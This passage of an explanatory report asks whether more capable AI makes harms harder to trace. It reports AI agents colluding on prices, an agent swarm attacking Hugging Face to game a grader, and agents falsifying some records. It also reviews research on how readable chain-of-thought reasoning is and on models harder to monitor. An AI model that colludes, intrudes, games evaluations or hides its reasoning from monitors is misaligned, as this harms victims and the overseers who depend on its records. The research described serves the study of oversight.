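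The models also wrote plans for later rounds, and the researchers' analysis suggests that concern about price wars in these plans helped keep prices up. A Q-learning program leaves only a table of numbers, so in this respect the more capable system left investigators more evidence. Such text isn't always accurate, so the researchers got stronger evidence by changing the instructions and seeing prices change.

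Sometimes an AI's messages leave little doubt about what it did. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had emailed its competitors in a vending-machine simulation and persuaded them to fix prices. An investigator would find it much harder to show collusion if the same agents had raised prices by watching one another, as the petrol stations may have done.

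### Experiments on social media feeds

Social media companies use models to decide which posts each person sees first, mostly by predicting what that person will click on, share or comment on. If someone becomes more hostile to a political party over an autumn, it is practically impossible to trace this to particular posts, since the person has also talked to friends, watched television and lived through an election campaign. Researchers can still measure the feed's effect, without knowing which post affected whom, by dividing many people at random into two groups and changing the feed for only one. If the group with the changed feed then averages 52 on a hostility scale and the other group averages 50, the change raised hostility by about 2 points.

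Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, ran an experiment with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 US election. For three months, more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram either kept their usual feed or saw the newest posts first. People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. But the researchers found no significant change in political polarisation, knowledge or offline participation. They published the results in July 2023, more than two years after the experiment ended.

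The result of an experiment like this depends on what the comparison group saw. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its usual ranking around the election, which reduced misinformation in people's feeds. The comparison group may therefore have seen less misinformation than usual. Random assignment can't correct for this, because the experiment compares only the two feeds that people actually received.

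Later experiments did find political effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run without the platform's help. Volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts on X expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, then moved those posts up or down in the feed. Over ten days during the 2024 election campaign, people who saw fewer such posts became warmer towards the opposing party by about 2 points out of 100, and people who saw more became colder by a similar amount. Because the researchers moved one kind of post instead of replacing the whole ranking, they could identify the cause of the change better than Guess and colleagues could have.

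*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) may explain the null result from 2020. It reports a 2023 experiment that assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a newest-first feed for seven weeks. Switching from the newest-first feed to the algorithm shifted some of people's political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. People had started following conservative activists while using the algorithm, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns the algorithm off could therefore find no effect even if the algorithm had changed people's opinions years earlier.

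All these experiments also change the feeds of a small share of users and leave everyone else's the same. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and newspapers may learn to write them, and people in both groups will read them. Comparing the groups then won't reveal this effect, because it reaches both. Similarly, giving one clinic an extra week's stock of the antibiotic would show how much that clinic benefits, but not what happens when every clinic tries to hold an extra week's stock and the manufacturer runs out.

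The ranking models process enormous amounts of data, but they are narrow tools and cannot plan or send messages as agents do. Disagreements about the models' effects are mostly about the comparison group, the length of the experiment and how users influence one another. These difficulties would remain even if the models were simple enough for anyone to understand.

### The attack on Hugging Face

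The fourth case involves far more capable systems. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

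Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions with the help of an AI model. But a victim's records can only show what intruders did on its systems. To find out why the agents broke in, investigators needed the agents' records, which OpenAI held.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an account based on those records. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but went back twice and spent six days there in total. They date the visits to 29–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August, and they published their report on 26 August.

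OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of exercises that measures hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The exercises' creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40% are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Late on 8 July, one of them left a message asking for help in a place that other agents could see. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using that place as a message board. Eventually about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

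Part of the chain of events that led the agents to Hugging Face is easy to follow. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board found a restricted dataset at Hugging Face that it thought might be useful, and asked the others whether anyone had access. The next day, another agent got access and said so on the board. On 11 July, after that agent found a way further in, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. Activity fell sharply early on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

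The investigators could reconstruct this because the agents had done much of their coordination in writing. They had given themselves names, assigned one another tasks and reported the results. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had at some point received a task that came, directly or through other agents, from a single coordinating agent. In the case of the drug wholesaler, a shared login would hide this sort of chain. The agents also wrote out their reasoning, and OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts that included it.

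There was still too much material to read easily. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), so the investigators relied on other AI agents to search and summarise them, using about $400,000 worth of computing. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and tended to accept the attackers' view of what they were doing. The investigators themselves at first mistook part of one agent's name for the name of a project phase, and realised this only on their third visit. They say that a careful person with enough time would have done better, but that nobody could have covered the material in six days without AI.

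These analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. An internal research model ran the rest. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the analysis agents lying, but they could check only some of the work by hand and aren't confident they would have noticed a lie.

The investigators could also test whether the records were complete. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Anyone who read only these would probably have overestimated how much of the agents' activity concerned Hugging Face. On the third visit the investigators received a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first. They then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection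 were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although most of the transcripts had small gaps. The agents had also falsified some of the records, but only on a small scale as far as the investigators could tell.

The records leave little doubt about the main sequence of events, the two models involved, the approximate number of agents and the importance of the message board. The investigators are less sure about the motive, but they write that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the exercises were scored, not at stealing the answers. The agents believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any solution obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents were apparently trying to get around this grader, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI did not use one. Someone with only Hugging Face's records would have had little chance of guessing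 this motive.

The evidence for this motive is what the agents wrote to themselves and to one another. It is consistent across many agents and fits their later behaviour. The main coordinator of the earlier cheating projects seemed to lose interest in the attack when it turned up nothing useful about the exercises. But AI agents selected and summarised many of the passages, and the investigators couldn't read all of them in context. The investigators also had no access to the internal model, so they couldn't run it again with, for example, a note saying that nobody would check the transcripts.

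The investigators know even less about why OpenAI's training produced agents that behave this way. OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, but this was outside the scope of the inquiry. One researcher suggested that the agents joined in because training had taught them to collaborate in certain situations, but the investigators did not test that idea. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators state that, apart from the removals they mention in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

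### What made tracing hard

The pricing studies come closest to a fair comparison, because they concern similar behaviour under different conditions. In these studies, researchers' access to the software affected how well they could explain its behaviour more than its capability did. When they owned simple pricing programs and could intervene in them, they could explain how the programs kept prices high. They could also learn a good deal about much more capable language models in the same sort of simulation. At the German petrol stations, they had only price data, and the mechanism remained uncertain even though the software was probably much less capable than GPT-4.

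| Case | Systems | What investigators had | What stayed uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Mostly simple trading programs | Trading records from many sources, but not the programs | How much each cause contributed |
| Simulated pricing | Simple learning programs and language models | Full records and the ability to intervene | Whether real markets work the same way |
| German petrol stations | Commercial pricing software | Prices | How the software raised margins |
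| Social media feeds | Large but narrow ranking models | Control over some people's feeds | Individual chains and effects on society |
| Hugging Face attack | Highly capable agents | Most messages and transcripts, but not the main model | Motive and origin in training |

Investigators of the Flash Crash and the Hugging Face attack had trouble for partly different reasons. After the crash, regulators had to combine records from many owners, and nobody could see what most of the trading programs had been designed to do. After the attack, one company held nearly all the relevant records, including the agents' reasoning, and the main difficulty was reading them. Wijk and colleagues published a detailed chronology 46 days after the attack began. Regulators took about three times as long to publish their final report on the crash, which had lasted only minutes. This difference doesn't show that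 the attack was easier to explain, because the two inquiries asked different questions and only the later one had AI systems to read the records.

Both inquiries revealed much more about the order of events than about what would have happened otherwise. The crash investigators couldn't repeat the day without Sarao, and the attack investigators couldn't rerun the agents with different beliefs about the grader. The feed experiments show that people can answer this kind of question without tracing any single chain of events, as long as they can assign the cause at random, which regulators can hardly do with a stock market crash.

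The agents' capability did make the Hugging Face case harder to investigate in some ways. Less capable agents probably could not have organised hundreds of others for days, and they would have left less for investigators to read. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume also would not falsify its records. But investigators could follow what the agents had done partly because the agents were able to plan and delegate in plain language.

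Five cases are too few to separate these influences, especially since somebody noticed each one and thought it worth investigating. None involves both highly capable agents and records scattered among many firms, as an investigation of the clinic's shortage would.

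## Whether more capable models are harder to predict and to read

In real events, researchers can rarely separate the effects of an AI system's capability from those of its speed, its connections or the records it leaves. Tests on single models come closer to isolating capability, because researchers can give a small model and a large one the same questions. These tests can't show what happens in a market full of agents, but they can show whether greater capability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict or its reasoning harder to follow.

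### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Suppose two purchasing agents each get 30% of their orders wrong. One always fails on the same kinds of order, such as anything priced in a foreign currency. The other has a 30% chance of failing on any order, and might get an order it failed right on a second try. A manager who has watched the first agent for a month knows which orders to check, but with the second she knows only how many mistakes to expect.

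Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference by having models attempt each question many times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Score each failure as 1 and each success as 0. Bias is then the model's average score on a question, and variance is how widely its attempts scatter around that average. If a model fails a question with probability *p*, its squared bias is *p*², its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the two add up to *p*. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

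error-incoherence = total variance / total error

| Invented model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same 30% of questions | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Fails every question 30% of the time | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Fails every question 3% of the time | 0.0009 | 0.0291 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The model in the last row makes a tenth as many mistakes as the others but has the highest error-incoherence. A model can therefore become more incoherent in this sense while surprising its users less often.

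Inconsistent mistakes are hard for an investigator to reproduce. An agent that fails 30% of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding on all of five reruns, while one that fails 3% of the time has an 86% chance. Greater capability might thus make failures rarer but harder to study, unless the firm has saved the random numbers needed to replay the original run.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The models usually attempted each question at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice questions, the main formula compared the probabilities a model gave to each answer, and squared error gave similar results.

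The clearest finding is that, on every task, the models' errors were less consistent on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were substantially less consistent, although about as accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because some questions may have several wrong answers that a long argument can make plausible but only one that a short argument can make plausible.

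The findings on model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the latter trend noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As size increased, the models improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it steadily.

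Simple arithmetic may explain some of the pattern on hard questions. With squared error, a small model that always fails a question has an error-incoherence of 0 on it, while a larger model that succeeds half the time has 0.5. The larger model is more accurate on that question but less predictable. As it improves further, its answers become predictable again because they are nearly always right. Variance is highest when the success rate *p* is 0.5, so a model is hardest to predict on tasks it gets right about half the time. If firms keep giving agents tasks at the limit of their abilities, the agents may seem equally erratic year after year, even though they have become reliable at all their earlier tasks.

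### What critics say about the measurements

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that in most of the experiments, errors become more consistent as models get larger, or their consistency doesn't change. For example, the errors of Google's Gemma 3 models became more consistent on four of five groups of questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest group. The post also objects to the word "incoherence", because a broken program that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. A superhuman system with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would count as highly incoherent, even if it almost always achieved its goal.

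Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that two of its three main comparisons show a clear link between intelligence and error-incoherence. One is the experiment with small imitative models, and the other is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by how intelligent and how coherent they seemed. But only the third comparison tested existing language models, and its result was mixed. He also argued that smarter models will do longer tasks, so their errors will become less consistent in practice. If he is right, task length is the immediate cause, and a firm that gave a more capable agent the same short jobs as before might see no change in the consistency of its errors.

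In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe an "inconsistent relationship" between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence. Their experiments don't show that larger size reliably makes models more or less consistent. This weakens both the simple view that smarter systems have more predictable results, which assumes that they pursue their goals consistently, and the opposite view that their results are less predictable.

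Firms can also reduce inconsistency by paying for several answers to the same question and averaging them. When Hägele and colleagues did this with o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. Averaging ten attempts by the second model in the table would cut its variance from 0.21 to 0.021 and its error-incoherence from 0.70 to about 0.19. Actions such as cancelling an order can't be averaged, but a wholesaler could ask an agent for ten recommendations before letting it act.

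### Whether models use the reasoning they write

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. People might be able to use this text to predict an agent's action or explain it afterwards, but only if the action depends on what the model wrote.

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested this on a puzzle in which four letters sit in four boxes and the model has to keep track of a series of swaps. The test works like this:

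1. The boxes start with A, B, C, D. After the model swaps boxes 1 and 2, it should write B, A, C, D.
2. Xin replaces this line with a wrong but possible arrangement, say C, A, B, D.
3. The model continues from there. Suppose the next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4.
4. If it answers C, A, D, B, it has relied on the altered line. If it answers B, A, D, C, it has worked out the correct arrangement some other way.

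The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the altered line 16 to 18% of the time, and the largest, with 14 billion, followed it 97 to 100% of the time. The Gemma and Llama families showed the same trend. Small models often failed because they couldn't do the swaps, so Xin also looked separately at the puzzles that a model had got right up to the altered line. Among models that were reasonably good at the puzzle, the larger ones still relied more on the text.

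On this task, greater capability made the models easier to predict. Someone who read the altered line and did the swaps could have predicted nearly every answer the largest models gave.

Xin cites an earlier study with the opposite result, in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that larger models often depended less on their written steps. Xin attributes the difference to the difficulty of the task. All the capable models needed written steps to solve puzzles with four or more swaps. With only two swaps, the post-trained Qwen3 models' success rate without written steps rose from 9% at the smallest size to 58% at the largest. A model that can do a task without written steps may still write out steps it doesn't need.

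So a model's reasoning on a given task can become harder to read as models improve, while reasoning on the hardest tasks they can manage remains readable. A future purchasing agent might decide on a routine cancellation without writing out any useful reasoning, but still need to write out a plan for supplying fifty clinics through the winter. This is less reassuring if routine decisions cause the trouble, as one did in the clinic's case.

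Xin tested models with at most 14 billion parameters on one artificial puzzle, and turned off the Qwen3 models' long-reasoning mode. Much larger models may be able to do many more steps without writing them down.

### Whether the text tells readers what they need

Even if a model uses its written reasoning, that reasoning may leave out something important. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. Young then checked how often models that switched to that answer acknowledged the hint in their reasoning. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models.

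The number of parameters a model used for each word explained only about 7% of the variation in these rates. Training methods and model families mattered more. For instance, two models with 32 billion parameters acknowledged the hints 56% and 81% of the time. Parameter count is a poor measure of capability, but Young also recorded each model's accuracy without hints. The six most accurate models acknowledged hints 78% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the other six. With only a dozen models from different developers, this doesn't show that greater capability makes models acknowledge hints more often, but it's no evidence that they do so less often.

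In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how much a weak model could get from a strong model's reasoning. They showed the weak model longer and longer parts of the reasoning and checked each time whether it could then find the right answer. They used more than 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models.

Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help the weak models less, but the correlation was weak, at −0.39 (where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, but its reasoning ranked eleventh for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking tied for third on accuracy and ranked first for usefulness. A capable model may skip steps that a weaker reader needs. Roytburg and colleagues included only problems that all the strong models had solved, so they did not test the problems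 where a stronger model's advantage was greatest.

GPT-OSS-120B, which appears in both studies, had the second-highest rate of acknowledging hints but came second to last in helping weaker readers. Which result matters more depends on what the reader wants to know. A regulator who suspects that a supplier's message improperly influenced the purchasing agent needs the agent to have mentioned the message, while an engineer looking for a mistake in the agent's calculations needs it to have shown its working.

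How easily people can read a model also depends on how much of its output they can see. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found that models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only about 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%, so a customer who saw only its answers would have had no sign that a hint had affected them. Roytburg and colleagues left out leading commercial models such as GPT-5 because the developers released only summaries of the reasoning. Some of the most capable models are therefore harder for outsiders to read because companies choose not to show the full reasoning.

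### Training and the case of GPT-6 Astra

Developers also influence readability through training, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect it to decline. Reasoning models learn largely from rewards for correct answers, which don't depend on whether people can understand the intermediate text. If developers use much more of this training, the text may drift away from ordinary language. The same training would then make models more capable and their reasoning harder to read.

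So far, experiments on small models don't show a regular decline in monitorability, or how useful a model's reasoning is to someone checking its behaviour, as ability improves. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) measured both during this kind of training and found that they were only weakly related, and that the direction varied. In one Qwen3 model, monitorability fell as the model got better at mathematics but rose as it got better at writing code. In another small model, it rose with mathematical ability but often fell with ability in other subjects.

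In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) took three models whose reasoning had become less informative through training and trained them further. They rewarded a close statistical connection between the reasoning and the output, so that someone who had read the reasoning could better guess what the model would do. This restored most or all of the lost monitorability, and also improved monitorability in models that had not been degraded. Developers therefore seem able to train for readability, at least in the models tested, although they may have less incentive to do so than to train for correct answers.

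The most worrying evidence about a leading model comes from its developer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding rests largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. In other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. A firm could therefore have fewer problems with Astra than with Sol but be less able to detect them by reading the model's reasoning.

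Astra and Sol differ in their training, and perhaps in their architecture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of capability. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times (Fortune, 2026). This could let a model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything, which Xin's results suggest people should watch for. Several of the experts alarmed by the design feared that other companies would copy it and take it further, until nobody could read the reasoning steps at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

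If developers adopt such designs because they work better or cost less, capability and opacity will rise together. Developers could still choose not to adopt them. Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead an effort to set an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

### Reading the model instead of the text

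Researchers can sometimes find information inside a model that hasn't yet appeared in its text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained small programs called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still reasoning. They also used another AI model to check whether the text so far indicated an answer.

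On fairly easy questions that mostly tested recall, the probes could predict the answer long before the reader could. The models often wrote as if they were still deliberating when they had in effect settled on an answer. On difficult science questions, the probes and the reader improved at more similar rates as the text went on. The researchers compared these rates using a measure that is 0 when they are equal. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier questions and only 0.012 on the harder ones. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, a smaller difference.

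Boppana and colleagues then compared DeepSeek-R1 with four smaller models trained to imitate it. On the easier questions, probes could generally predict a larger model's answer earlier in its reasoning. The smallest model's answer was close to unpredictable at first and became clear only in the second half. The three middle sizes, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, gave similar results. The larger models probably knew more of the answers already.

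A reader of the text could thus tell less about when the larger, more capable model had settled on an answer, but someone probing its internal activity could tell more. A wholesaler that rents its purchasing agent from an AI company would usually be able to read only the text, while the AI company could probe the internal activity.

A probe predicts what the model will answer but doesn't explain why. A manager using one might learn that the agent is about to cancel an order, but not which price, stock level or message led to the decision. Probes also need training examples with known outcomes. Researchers could supply thousands of multiple-choice questions, but nobody has thousands of examples of a purchasing agent causing a shortage three weeks later. Still, the results are evidence that a model's internals need not become less informative as models get larger.

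### Forecasting the next model

People can also try to predict how good a model will be before anyone has trained it. Hägele and colleagues point out that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, generally falls along a smooth curve as the model grows:

loss ∝ N<sup>−α</sup>

Here N is the number of parameters and α is a constant that researchers can estimate from smaller models. If α were 0.1, a model ten times as large would have a loss of 10<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 79%, of the smaller model's. A developer can therefore estimate its next model's loss before training it.

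A steady trend in an average can still hide sudden changes on particular tasks. In Xin's longest puzzles, the model has to follow 24 swaps, and a single mistake will usually spoil the answer. If it gets each step right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it gets all 24 right with probability *q*<sup>24</sup>:

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 24 right |
|---|---|
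| 0.90 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 29% |
| 0.99 | 79% |

Someone who tracked only complete answers would see the model go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding, even though its accuracy on single steps rose by nine percentage points. Xin notes that researchers argued about this in 2022 and 2023, when some abilities seemed to appear abruptly in larger models. Some researchers replied that the jump could depend on the choice of measure. Many jobs that firms want agents to do also require a series of correct steps. A purchase with 24 stages, for example, may fail completely if any one of them goes wrong.

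Even a good general measure can predict a particular result poorly. In Xin's data, a Gemma model and a Qwen3 model were almost equally accurate on the steps before the altered line (94% and 93%), but the Gemma model solved 30% of the 24-swap puzzles and the Qwen3 model solved 45%. The post-trained Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters solved 69%, while its 4-billion-parameter counterpart solved 85%. Extending the trend from the smaller models would therefore have overestimated the larger model's score. Compression may have caused the drop, because Xin compressed the largest models to fit them on one graphics card. When Xin compressed the 4-billion-parameter model in the same way, its score fell to 68%.

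These misses don't show that more capable models are harder to forecast, because they arose among small models, from differences in training and perhaps in how one researcher ran them. They do show why a developer can predict its next model's average performance and still be surprised by what it can do. Such a surprise may matter a great deal to a wholesaler. If its new purchasing agent can complete negotiations that the old one always failed at, rival agents will face unfamiliar behaviour, and their past records will be a poor guide to how they react.

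### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed only capability. Comparing models of different sizes comes closest, but size is an imperfect proxy for capability, and most comparisons changed other things as well.

| Study | What it compared | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Hägele and colleagues | Models of different sizes within a family | How long the models reasoned |
| Xin | 25 models from four families | Training data and methods, and compression of the largest models |
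| Young | 12 models from nine families | Training method and architecture |
| Roytburg and colleagues | 12 models from several developers | Training method and writing style |
| Boppana and colleagues | A large model and smaller imitations | Architecture and training method |
| *Monitorability as a Free Gift* | The same models at different points in training | Amount and type of training |
| OpenAI | Two successive commercial models | Training, and perhaps architecture |

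More importantly, all of these studies tested single models, while the argument that capability makes effects untraceable is about networks of agents. A proper test would keep the network, tasks and logs the same and change only the models inside the agents.

Researchers could do this with a simulated antibiotic market. Suppose it contains one manufacturer, twenty wholesalers and fifty clinics, each with its own agent. Every agent uses a weak model in one set of runs and a strong model in another. The instructions, tools, permissions, starting stocks and logging are the same in both sets. The agents take turns on a fixed clock so that a faster model gains no advantage.

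Before each run, forecasters would predict which orders the agents would cancel and which clinics would run short. Afterwards, investigators with the same logs and the same amount of time would try to explain any shortage. The researchers could check these explanations by rerunning the market many times with and without the suspected actions. They would score predicting steps, predicting results and tracing causes separately.

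Strong agents would probably cause fewer shortages, but the remaining ones might be unusually hard to explain. For a fair comparison, the researchers could insert the same cancellation at the start of some runs and test how well investigators trace its effects. They should also report how often shortages happen without an inserted cancellation, since a firm might reasonably prefer one baffling shortage to ten that are easy to explain.

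More capable agents might also send more messages or hand tasks on more often. If the researchers limited messages and handovers to the same number in every run, they would learn whether capability itself makes chains of the same length harder to trace. If they then removed the limits, any further drop in the investigators' scores would show how much of the effect comes from longer chains. This second result would matter more to a regulator deciding whether to limit how agents delegate.

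The researchers would also need to vary the investigators' tools. They could first give every investigator the same AI model to read the logs, then give some of them a model as strong as the agents. If the stronger model offset the added difficulty of investigating stronger agents, opacity would not have to grow as both improved. In another set of runs, the researchers could delete half the logs. If that hindered investigators much more than switching from weak agents to strong ones, the case for blaming opacity on poor records would be far stronger than it is now.

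Making a model more capable always changes something else about it, such as its size or the amount of its training. The researchers could partly control for this with several pairs of models, including one pair that differs mainly in size and another mainly in training time. If investigators struggled more with the stronger model in every pair, capability would be the most likely explanation. The pricing studies have already put language models into simulated markets, so a small version of the experiment looks feasible. However, real firms would adapt over months in ways that a simulation might miss.
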